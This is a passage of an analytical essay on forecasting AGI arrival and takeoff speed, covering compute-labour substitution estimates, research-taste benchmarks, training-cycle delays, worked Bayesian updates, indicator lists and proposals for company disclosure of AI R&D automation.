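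Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power at 2.58, which would mean that compute is hardly a bottleneck. But when they counted experiments near the scale of the largest models instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

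A hypothetical example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of computation falls tenfold, and companies use 100 times as much research compute per employee. A tenfold change in relative price has produced a hundredfold change in the mix of inputs, which implies an elasticity of 2. Now suppose the largest training runs also grew 100-fold over the same period. Each employee can run as many near-frontier experiments as before, but each experiment costs ten times as much. Measured in experiments, the mix of inputs stayed the same despite the change in price, so the elasticity is zero.

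The choice between the two therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The data are too limited to show whether they can. There were only 27 observations, and many wages were estimates from job postings and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio they took from one report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was constant, getting its level wrong would not matter, but if it varied, the near-zero estimate could be badly wrong.

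### Reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck

Davidson gives several reasons to think compute will constrain AI research less than machinery constrains factories. Economists typically estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital from data in which the ratio between them varies only about twofold, and a software intelligence explosion would change it by orders of magnitude. Their estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise around whichever input has become plentiful. Reorganising takes people years, but fast-thinking AI might do it in days or weeks.

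Manufacturing data also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them better. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that AI progress would go six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one. Better researchers might run smaller experiments, design them better, or stop failing ones early. For this reason, Davidson finds a ceiling below a tenfold speed-up implausible, though he allows that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

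He also argues that research needs experiments, and that these take less compute as software improves. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that better software doesn't increase their number because the frontier moves too. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years, yet software progress didn't slow. That is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but it is less convincing if much of the measured progress came from running old ideas at larger scales, as the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest.

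Davidson concludes that the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so compute might not slow progress much until research labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. He estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

An AI company could test this before AGI by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents as the labour to reduce the cost. A company can also increase the number of agents a hundredfold for one project, which would reach the part of the table where the rows differ. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

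### Research taste

Choosing better experiments is one way around a shortage of chips. A researcher who gets the same result from half the computation has, in effect, doubled the company's experiment compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures research taste by this saving in compute. Jaffe and Sherburn work at P-Zero Research, whose unpublished tests had already influenced the AI Futures Project's August forecasts.

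Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark has eight open-ended tasks in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The AI being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code so that coding ability doesn't affect the comparison. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

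Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as that baseline, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before then.

By contrast, the quality of the final results, measured against the expert's final score, has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant acceleration. Reaching a good answer quickly is a different skill from ending with a better one, and even Claude Fable 5.1 improved its solution after the thirtieth hour in only 43% of its runs. If the hard part of AI research is getting past the point where good researchers stall, the slower trend is probably more relevant.

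Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's August settings. The share of simulations in which better research taste alone keeps progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Most of the change in date should come from a faster takeoff, because taste has little influence in the model until coding is nearly automated.

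They also combined it with Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which is that each additional ECI point must raise research effort by about 15.4%. At the TasteVal rate, a point raises the effective supply of experiment compute by 15.1%. It also raises the productivity of AI researchers by an uncertain amount, which Cunningham and colleagues put between 15% and 30%. The two gains are weighted by the shares of research spending that go to compute and to researchers.

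Suppose the second figure is 20%. If a company splits its research budget equally between experiments and running AI researchers, a point adds about 17.6%, which is enough. If it splits the budget equally between experiments, AI researchers and human researchers, a point adds only 11.7%. So a company that still pays many human researchers could be well short of self-sustaining acceleration, then pass the threshold just by automating their jobs. Forecasters who look only at today's pace of progress would miss this reason to expect a faster takeoff.

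### What TasteVal leaves out

All of this assumes that the skills TasteVal doesn't test, such as choosing which problems are worth solving and running many experiments in parallel on far more than one chip, improve as fast as those it does. TasteVal's tasks also have a clear score that usually takes under ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two models, one older and one newer, fell by roughly half. Both lost similar proportions, so there was no sign that progress is slower on messier work, but four tasks are too few to say much.

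None of the 540 classified submissions contained a newly invented method. The models mostly tuned or combined published techniques. But the human experts' submissions didn't contain a new method either, so this may only show that 40 hours on one chip is too little to invent one.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 chip-hours each to find a technique as good as one in a recent post-training paper that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15% of the paper's gain after Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none of it. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs to benefit from random variation. Newer models that had probably memorised the paper still fell short of its score, so implementing a known idea was also a bottleneck. The experiment covered only one discovery, and Owen and Bye think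 models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

Tests of whether AI can choose good problems give mixed results:

- In political science, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions.
- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had models write research proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches.

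*IdeaTaste* scores models on how well they agree with people, so a model with better taste than the researchers it is compared with could score badly. People also disagree with each other about taste. Anthropic built a benchmark from experienced researchers' preferences between pairs of AI safety proposals, and estimates that human researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time. Even so, AI may not improve as fast at choosing problems as at choosing experiments. If it doesn't, the Automated Coder could arrive on time, but an AI that can direct research could come years later. AGI would also be delayed, because directing research is one of the things human professionals do.

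### Time that money can't shorten

A company has to finish a training run before it benefits from most of the ideas in it. Equations for r leave out this delay by treating improvement as continuous, as though each gain in software were immediately available to the AI researchers. Toby Ord examines the delay in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build.

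In the usual equations, any acceleration that continues under the same rule leads to a vertical asymptote, a date by which capability becomes infinite. The asymptote indicates how explosive the growth is and isn't meant literally. Ord shows that if improvement comes in separate cycles, an asymptote requires infinitely many cycles before some date, so the time per cycle has to shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. If the first cycle takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, all of them finish within two years. If the cycles take a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no asymptote, however large the gain from each cycle.

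An AI can improve itself in seconds by rewriting the software tools around it, but that affects only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, and Ord expects those gains to run out quickly unless the model improves too. Redesigning the main stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades. He therefore thinks it very unlikely that the time between generations can get arbitrarily close to zero. A likely course is that progress accelerates while AI replaces slow human steps, continues at a constant but much faster growth rate once the improvement cycle can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

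In the stylised example, the fast case takes about 22 months, with doublings that start at five months and get a fifth shorter each time. If every doubling needed its own training run and a run took three months, the first three doublings would be unaffected, the other seven would take three months each, and the total would rise to about 33 months. The slow case would still take about 166 months, because none of its doublings is shorter than five months. A minimum cycle would therefore rule out the fastest takeoffs without affecting slow ones. If one run could include several doublings' worth of improvements, the delay in the fast case would be smaller.

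(An asymptote isn't necessary for a dramatic takeoff. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would already produce a decade of progress every year.)

Long training runs probably don't delay AGI relative to current forecasts. Companies already wait months for these runs, so the trends that forecasters extrapolate include the delay. Training time becomes a new constraint only when the rest of the cycle has sped up, which is why allowing for it slowed takeoff in the AI Futures Project's forecast but hardly changed the arrival date. Ord suggests that companies should report their generation times, particularly for the main stage of training and for reinforcement learning. A steady fall in those times would be evidence about takeoff speed that benchmark scores don't provide. Growth rates alone are less helpful. Successive monthly gains of 10%, 20% and 30% are faster than exponential,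 but they don't show that an asymptote lies ahead.

A larger workforce may not shorten research projects much, because researchers often need one result before they can choose the next experiment. Suppose a project needs ten rounds, each with three days of thought and four days of computing, or 70 days in all. AI that thinks 30 times as fast cuts the thinking to a tenth of a day per round, but the project still takes 41 days. Adding a thousand more AI researchers lets the company try more ideas in each round, but each round still has to finish before the next can start. Better judgment about which experiments to run helps more. If it halved the number of rounds, the project would take about three weeks.

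Jaffe and Sherburn make the same distinction about computing power. A longer run allows more rounds of learning, whereas more chips allow only more experiments per round. Their 2.3-fold figure therefore means getting the same result on the same chip in half the time or a little less, not in the same time with half the chips. With Davidson and Houlden's median exponent of 0.3, a thousandfold increase in parallel labour makes research about eight times as fast. Sequential research is common well before AGI, so this limit also slows AGI's arrival a little, but human teams are small enough that companies can still gain a lot by adding researchers.

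### Data and feedback from the world

Better algorithms and more chips help only if an AI has something to learn from. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. Ord warns that performance may level off where no such check exists. Even unlimited effective compute might not make an AI good at everything, because existing training data lacks much of what people know about context and much of what they can do but can't put into words.

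Mathematics and code have the quickest feedback. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests, and the AI can try again straight away. If each check takes ten minutes, a year allows more than 52,000 attempts in sequence. Biology is slower because cells take time to grow and patients take time to respond to treatment. A three-month experiment allows four rounds a year, and a drug trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, however many AI scientists design it. AI scientists could choose better drug candidates, run thousands of experiments in parallel, or replace some experiments with simulations, but they would have to check the simulations against the same slow measurements before relying on them.

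AI research mostly gets quick feedback, so slow feedback in other fields could produce the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe. They also cite earlier work by Ho and colleagues, which found that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the same data. If so, data may never become the main constraint. Economic growth from AI would also generate new data, though only as fast as the economy changes.

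Slow experiments should delay superintelligence, and especially its effects on medicine and industry, more than they delay AGI. To match a professional biologist, AI can learn from experiments that people have already done and written up. Human biologists also have to wait for their cultures to grow, so the wait doesn't stop AI from equalling them. Getting far beyond them, however, requires experiments that nobody has run. Missing data could delay AGI itself. If there are no usable records of how people exercise judgement or manage others, AI may take longer to match professionals at those tasks, which would make AGI arrive later.

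Before AGI arrives, we can test whether gains on tasks that can be checked automatically carry over to work that only people can grade. If a new training method raises scores on mathematics and code but barely changes experts' ratings of a model's business plans or experimental designs, the software loop could speed up a great deal without bringing AGI much closer.

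## Which near-term observations would move one estimate and not the other?

If a forecaster thinks early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together, evidence about when AGI arrives can change their view of takeoff, even if that evidence has nothing to do with takeoff itself. A small example with invented probabilities shows roughly how large the effect is.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Total |
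|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Late arrival | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

This forecaster gives fast takeoff a 60% chance if AGI arrives early (0.30 out of 0.50), but only 30% if it arrives late.

### A worked update

Suppose something happens that is twice as likely if AGI arrives early as if it arrives late, whether takeoff is fast or slow. The forecaster doubles both numbers in the early row, which brings the total of the four cases to 1.50, then divides all four by 1.50 so that they add up to 1 again. Early arrival rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Fast takeoff also rises, from 0.45 to 0.50, but only because more of the probability is now in the early row, where fast takeoff is more likely.

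Evidence about takeoff speed also changes the estimate of when AGI arrives. If an observation is twice as likely under fast takeoff, regardless of when AGI arrives, it doubles the fast column and brings the total to 1.45. Dividing by that total raises the probability of fast takeoff to 0.62 and of early arrival to 0.55.

Even if the forecaster became certain that AGI would arrive early, that alone would raise their probability of fast takeoff only to 0.60. Raising it further would require evidence that is more likely under fast takeoff than under slow takeoff for the same arrival date.

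An observation leaves the estimate of takeoff speed unchanged if it is equally likely under fast and slow takeoff, once each probability is averaged over early and late arrival. For an observation that bears only on arrival, this requires fast takeoff to be as probable after an early arrival as after a late one. A forecaster with the same totals who thought arrival and takeoff speed were unrelated would put 0.225 on early arrival with fast takeoff and 0.225 on late arrival with fast takeoff. Evidence about arrival would then leave that forecaster's probability of fast takeoff at 0.45.

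Evidence for early arrival can also make fast takeoff less likely. Someone who expects there to be a large stock of unused chips if AGI arrives late might assign a probability of 0.20 to early and fast, 0.30 to early and slow, and 0.25 to each of the late cases. The same evidence for early arrival would then lower their probability of fast takeoff from 0.45 to 0.43.

### Eleven observations

The table rates some observations that forecasters could make in the next few years. "Weak" means a likelihood ratio below about 1.5, "moderate" means 1.5 to 3, and "strong" means more than 3. Takeoff is measured from AGI onwards. The ratings are rough judgements, and they leave out spillover between the two estimates, which depends on how each forecaster thinks they are related.

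| Observation | Arrival | Takeoff | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons keep doubling about every four months | Earlier, moderate | None | Fast and slow takeoffs can both follow a steady trend |
| Experts rate AI's open-ended work as highly as their colleagues' | Earlier, strong | Faster, weak | Most of the gap between benchmarks and real jobs would close |
| AI learns new skills on the job from a few examples | Earlier, strong | Faster, moderate | Most jobs need this, and it makes scarce data and slow experiments less of a limit |
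| Companies cut spending on data centres | Later, moderate | Slower, weak | Training runs grow more slowly, but a software-driven takeoff would use chips that companies already own |
| Chip growth slows and software progress holds up | Earlier, weak to moderate | Faster, strong | Progress depends less on computing power than many forecasters think |
| In a trial that varies labour and compute separately, 100 times the labour makes research about ten times as fast | Earlier, weak | Faster, strong | AGI would bring a huge increase in labour without an equal increase in chips |
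| Laboratories with little compute make large advances | Earlier, weak | Faster, moderate | Researchers can make important discoveries with cheap experiments |
| Methods that work in small experiments usually fail at large scale | Later, weak | Slower, moderate | Many AI researchers would have to wait for a few expensive experiments |
| Uplift stops rising while models keep improving | Later, moderate | Slower, weak to moderate | The effect depends on what people are still needed for |
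| Spending more on research agents soon stops producing improvements | Later, weak | Slower, moderate | A larger AI workforce would add little |
| Each generation of models takes less time to develop than the last | Earlier, weak | Faster, moderate | The feedback loop can turn more quickly |

### Cases that are harder to rate

The rating for time horizons depends on what the forecaster expected. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of early AGI at 50%, and gives the trend an 80% chance of lasting another year if AGI is early and a 40% chance if it is late. If the trend lasts, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the probability of early AGI rises to 67%. A break in the trend is three times as likely if AGI is late (60% against 20%), so it would lower the probability of early AGI to 25%. A forecaster who was already sure that the trend would last the year, whatever the arrival date, should hardly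 change their forecast when it does.

A slowdown in chip growth would be a natural experiment on how much software progress depends on compute, but outsiders might not be able to detect the effect. Suppose a company's experiment compute has been growing 2.5-fold a year and slows to 1.7-fold, while its software efficiency has been tripling each year. If software progress depends entirely on experiment compute, it should eventually slow to about 1.9-fold a year. Over two years at that rate, efficiency would rise 3.6-fold instead of ninefold. Published estimates of software progress over the same period already differ from one another by more than that gap. A company that measured its own efficiency consistently could probably detect the slowdown. It would have to track the chips it uses for experiments as well as the chips it buys, because it could offset slower purchases by moving chips from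 serving customers to running experiments.

The same result would also affect the arrival estimate of anyone who expects AGI in the 2030s, but it would hardly change the estimate of someone who expects it in 2028.

Commenters on Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025) disagreed mainly about whether small experiments are good guides to large ones. One argued that methods that work on small models often fail on large ones, and that each new method also has to work with the rest of a complicated training system. If companies really needed more engineers to run small experiments, they could already have hired them. On this view, AI short of AGI could make researchers at most about twice as productive. Another commenter replied that engineers also make experiments cheaper, and that AI engineers would take few chips away from experiments. Running 50 copies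 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a quarter of the time would have cost about $400,000 a year, roughly one engineer's pay. Since then, AI alone may have sped up progress at Anthropic about 1.7-fold, based on METR's figures. Speeding up overall progress that much normally requires a larger gain in researchers' productivity, so the limit of two now looks too low.

Frequent failures at large scale would still be only moderate evidence for a slow takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms stop helping once A exceeds T, so a company with a fixed stock of chips soon stops making progress. But they point out that researchers may have found mostly large-scale methods because their computing budgets kept growing. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have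 reason to look for methods that work at small scale, as university laboratories already do.

A stall in uplift is easy to misread because it can have different causes. Suppose people have to do a fifth of the research and AI does the rest almost instantly. However good AI gets at its share, uplift can't go above 5 until AI learns to do the last fifth too. If research is held up because AI lacks judgement that people have to supply, the stall points to a later AGI but is little evidence about how fast AI improves once it has that judgement. But if researchers are mostly waiting for experiments to finish, AGI would have to wait too, so the stall is evidence for a slower takeoff. To identify the cause, a company would need to know how its researchers spend their time.

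A July 2026 METR test, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, already provides some evidence about returns to spending on research agents. Agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors' labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. The test covered only one task, and METR took the agents' curve of speed-up against spending from a single run. Repeating the test on each new model would be more useful. If newer agents keep making progress until they have spent millions of dollars rather than thousands, a large AI workforce could achieve much more than the July result suggests.

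### Two published lists of indicators

Newman, who heads the Golden Gate Institute for AI, published his list in January 2025 to help people tell a fast path to AGI from a slow one. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. In his slow scenario, AI is as common as the smartphone by 2035 but has not changed how society works overall, and AI researchers work only twice as fast with it. Even in his fast scenario, he had trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028.

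*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* (2026), a LessWrong post, is about whether software improvements alone could take AI from near-human level to superintelligence. Its author grades most of the evidence by strength.

| Newman's indicators of early AGI | The LessWrong author's indicators of fast takeoff |
|---|---|
| Reasoning models keep improving, including on tasks without clear right answers | Progress keeps accelerating after the chip supply nears its limits (strong) |
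| AI does work that depends on a company's own documents and context | High-quality trials show that research labour produces compounding gains (strong) |
| Companies widely use agents for longer and longer tasks | Laboratories with little compute keep making large contributions (strong) |
| Systems become harder to trick | Results from small experiments carry over to large models (strong) |
| Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically | Companies with less compute keep up through talent (medium) |
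| At least one breakthrough a year matches the arrival of reasoning models | Coding agents give programmers large uplift (weak) |

The lists have little in common. Newman thought the most important question was probably how much AI was speeding up AI research, but he left it off his list because he doubted outsiders could see the answer. Almost everything on his list concerns what AI can do and how widely people use it. The LessWrong author gives little weight to AI's coding ability, because research taste will probably be the main constraint once AI does all the coding.

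A fall in data-centre spending belongs on both lists. For Newman, it would be a sign that AGI is further away. For the LessWrong author, it would allow one of the most informative tests of takeoff, since rising compute could no longer explain continued acceleration. A forecaster could therefore push back their date for AGI as soon as spending fell and, a year or two later, expect a faster takeoff if progress had kept accelerating.

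Breakthroughs appear in both lists too. Newman wanted at least one a year, preferably one that lets AI keep learning after training. The LessWrong author counts a constant interval between major advances as weak evidence that ideas aren't getting much harder to find. It is weak because we can infer little from past discoveries about how hard it will be to make the ones nobody has looked for yet.

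Newman expected that if AGI was only a few years away, there would be major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. So far, scores on difficult mathematics have risen about as far as they can, agents now do long tasks, and spending on data centres has soared. Progress on work without clear right answers is much less convincing, judging by results that researchers at METR and Epoch AI graded themselves. On Newman's list, this mix fits AGI in the next several years better than AGI in the next one or two.

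The table of eleven observations gives less weight to advances by laboratories with little compute than the LessWrong author does. One reason, given in a footnote to *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, is that outsiders may not know whether the leading companies had already made the same discovery. A small laboratory may also have trained its model on the outputs of a larger laboratory's model, in which case its success depended on the larger laboratory's chips.

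### Do today's returns apply after AGI?

A commenter on the LessWrong list questioned whether any evidence from before AGI could settle the matter. Software alone may be able to produce superintelligence only if AI can scale up some ingredient of thought that humanity can hardly scale up. This might be the ability to reach good designs with far fewer experiments, or to work out in months theory that would have taken people a thousand years. Since people have never been able to scale up this ingredient, the history of human research contains no information about what happens if AI does.

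The author agreed that research late in takeoff might look so different that human experience is a poor guide. But early in takeoff, AI researchers may work much like a very large human workforce, especially if people still manage them. If returns are too low for that workforce to speed up progress, acceleration is less likely to start. The author also expected partial automation to provide more relevant evidence before AGI.

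The commenter replied that if the first AI able to replace human researchers doesn't set off an explosion, a later one still might. Each failure rules out an explosion only at the level of capability reached so far. By the time there were enough failures to be convincing, companies would have far more chips, and any explosion would no longer depend on software alone.

The author's reply seems right about the beginning of takeoff, and the commenter's objection is a good reason to discount the evidence. Suppose that if today's returns are a good guide, a finding has an 80% chance of appearing if takeoff will be fast and a 20% chance if it will be slow. If they aren't a good guide, it has a 50% chance either way. A forecaster who thinks today's returns are as likely to be a good guide as not should average these chances, giving 65% for fast takeoff and 35% for slow. The likelihood ratio then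 falls from 4 to about 1.9, and in the example at the start, the probability of fast takeoff rises from 0.45 to 0.60 instead of 0.77.

The author expects some evidence within a year and "reasonably decisive evidence by 2030". Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the Automated Coder by mid 2028 and mid 2030 respectively, or slightly earlier. If those dates are right, much of this evidence would arrive only after AI had started to take over the research.

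### Experiments that could separate labour from compute

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the existing data and assumptions are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve them. The most useful experiment would probably be the trial Cunningham and colleagues propose, which would randomly assign amounts of labour and experiment compute.

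Their cheapest substitute, a survey of managers about the effect of doubling either input or both, can't reveal much about the elasticity of substitution. With labour and compute weighted equally, the standard formula gives these speeds relative to today's:

| Elasticity | Twice the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 |

To tell an elasticity of 0.5 from one of 1, a manager would have to judge whether doubling the staff makes research 33% or 41% faster. Nobody can make an estimate that precise. The two elasticities imply very different speedups if the staff grows 100-fold, but no manager has experience of anything like that.

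The survey is better for estimating how much weight each input has. A few weeks of interviews could provide this evidence about takeoff, which years of benchmark results can't. Suppose managers expect 20% more progress from twice the researchers and 50% more from twice the compute. Compute then has just over two thirds of the weight and labour just under one third. At an elasticity of 1, progress on fixed chips would speed up only if r were above about 3.2, which is higher than nearly all the central estimates.

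Suppose a trial gave some teams 100 times as many agents as others, with the same experiment compute. It would need only a few teams to distinguish a twofold gain from a tenfold one. If the gain were tenfold, and that result were four times as likely with fast takeoff as without it, the forecaster in the opening example would raise fast takeoff from 0.45 to 0.77. Early arrival would rise from 0.50 to 0.60, entirely through spillover from the fast-takeoff estimate.

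In the trial, the company would have to count the agents' computing power separately from that used for experiments. A trial of a few weeks would give teams little time to reorganise their work around abundant labour, so it could make compute look like a tighter limit than it would be in the long run. Today's agents also have worse judgement than an AGI would, so a small gain might reflect poor choices of experiment rather than a shortage of chips. Repeating the trial with each new generation of agents would help to distinguish these two explanations.

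### Could outsiders get the data?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and what effects this has. Ten cover the extent of automation or the pace of progress, and the other four cover only human oversight. The paper rates how feasible each metric is to collect and how sensitive it would be for a company to share. The last column below is a judgement about which estimate each metric would mainly inform.

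| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Mainly informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | High | Low | Arrival |
| Staff reports of AI use and productivity | High | Low | Arrival |
| How researchers divide their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Both |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed result | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Takeoff |
| Compute's share of research spending | High | Moderate | Takeoff |
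| How a company divides its compute between activities | Moderate to high | High | Takeoff |

The data that companies would be most willing to share are mainly about when AGI arrives. Companies have reason to withhold how they divide their compute, because competitors could learn a lot from it. Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many leading developers stopped disclosing even the compute used for the main stage of training.

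Many of the metrics also measure automation after it has happened. If a company automated almost all of its research but still depended on people for one step, such as setting the overall direction, most of the metrics would show extensive automation without much acceleration. Automating that last step could then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. Companies might also understate how much they have automated if they feared government intervention, so Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations check or collect the figures.

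Cunningham and colleagues ask for data that they could use directly in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. The biggest gaps they identify are in data on how fast software efficiency grows inside companies, how companies divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on how much of that spending goes to running AI researchers.

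That missing figure could change r considerably. Suppose software efficiency, research staff and experiment compute all triple in a year, while the computing power for research agents grows 100-fold. The growth of total research effort is an average of these growth rates, weighted by spending. If agents account for 5% of spending, r is about 0.86. If they account for 20%, r is about 0.61. (The formula assumes steady growth, which a 100-fold jump obviously isn't, so the true return could be higher if the benefits of the extra effort take time to appear.)

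Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that Cotra would like a simpler disclosure, in which companies publish their best internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. Companies usually publish scores only when they release a model, so one could have a much stronger unreleased model without outsiders knowing. Cotra would also like to know what fraction of code changes AI both writes and reviews. This is more informative than the share of code that AI writes, because a company that lets AI approve its own changes has delegated some judgement as well as the writing of code. Regular internal scores would mainly be evidence about when AGI arrives, although a growing gap between internal and public models could be an early sign of acceleration.

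Companies could give their figures to a third party that published only an industry average, but Cotra doubts this would keep them anonymous, because there are so few leading companies. She also prefers publication to confidential reports to a government agency, since researchers are still working out which indicators matter and a small agency might struggle to interpret them in time. Chan and colleagues favour confidential reporting for the most sensitive metrics. That may be the only way to get compute data, even if fewer people can check the conclusions.

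### What the law requires

Current law requires little of this. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general requirement in American law for developers to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour or alarming new capabilities. California, New York and Illinois have gone further, with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's law is in force, and the other two take effect in January 2027.

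Of these, California's law comes closest to addressing AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, it requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. A company can do that without revealing how fast its software is improving or how much compute its agents use. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, which is useful for forecasting when AGI arrives but isn't enough to calculate r.

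One proposal to close the gap is a framework that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published in October. It would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Whether this would help forecasters estimate takeoff speed depends on what companies must disclose. A company could truthfully report that AI writes nearly all of its code, and forecasters would still not know how much faster research would go with 100 times as many agents.

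### Would the data settle the dispute?

Better data might not bring forecasters into agreement. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Most participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to superintelligence or slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas. The workshop concluded that new data on automation might not resolve this disagreement, so an intelligence explosion could be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

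Each group had ways to explain evidence that seemed to favour the other. At the time, AI was bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict rapid improvement once companies fixed them. When AI automates more research tasks, people who expect fast progress see a growing source of acceleration. People who expect slow progress can reply that companies first automate the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, so rapid progress now only brings AI sooner to the tasks it can't do.

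The two groups' theories also make similar predictions about the early stages. Toner and colleagues describe an "explosion" and a "fizzle", and AI does a growing fraction of the research in both. The two scenarios differ in whether the resulting improvements are large enough to produce still larger ones. In another scenario, which they call an "expanding pie", researchers keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Progress could still be very fast, but people would remain essential. A record of how researchers' jobs change would help distinguish an expanding pie from the other two, but not an explosion from a fizzle.

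The most relevant evidence may also come late. Toner and colleagues arrange research skills on a ladder, from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and generating ideas, to setting strategy at the top. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. Researchers have since built some for choosing experiments and proposing ideas, but AI may reach the top rung only shortly before it can do all the research. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how long AI takes to get from each rung to the next. Those times would help predict when research will be fully automated, but would be much less useful for predicting what happens afterwards.

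CSET's finding describes well how forecasters argue, but it is too pessimistic about evidence in general. If one group gave an observation a 60% chance and the other gave it 20%, the observation favours the first group three to one when it happens, even if the second group can explain it afterwards. But forecasters rarely state such probabilities beforehand. Cotra recommends the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and experienced forecasters for detailed predictions about the next six months, year and five years. Mogensen and Stockton report that she values the panel partly because participants explain the worldviews behind their predictions, so others can later check whose worldview did better. Before a company runs a trial of labour and compute, forecasters who disagree about r could each state how much faster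 they expect research to go with 100 times as many agents.
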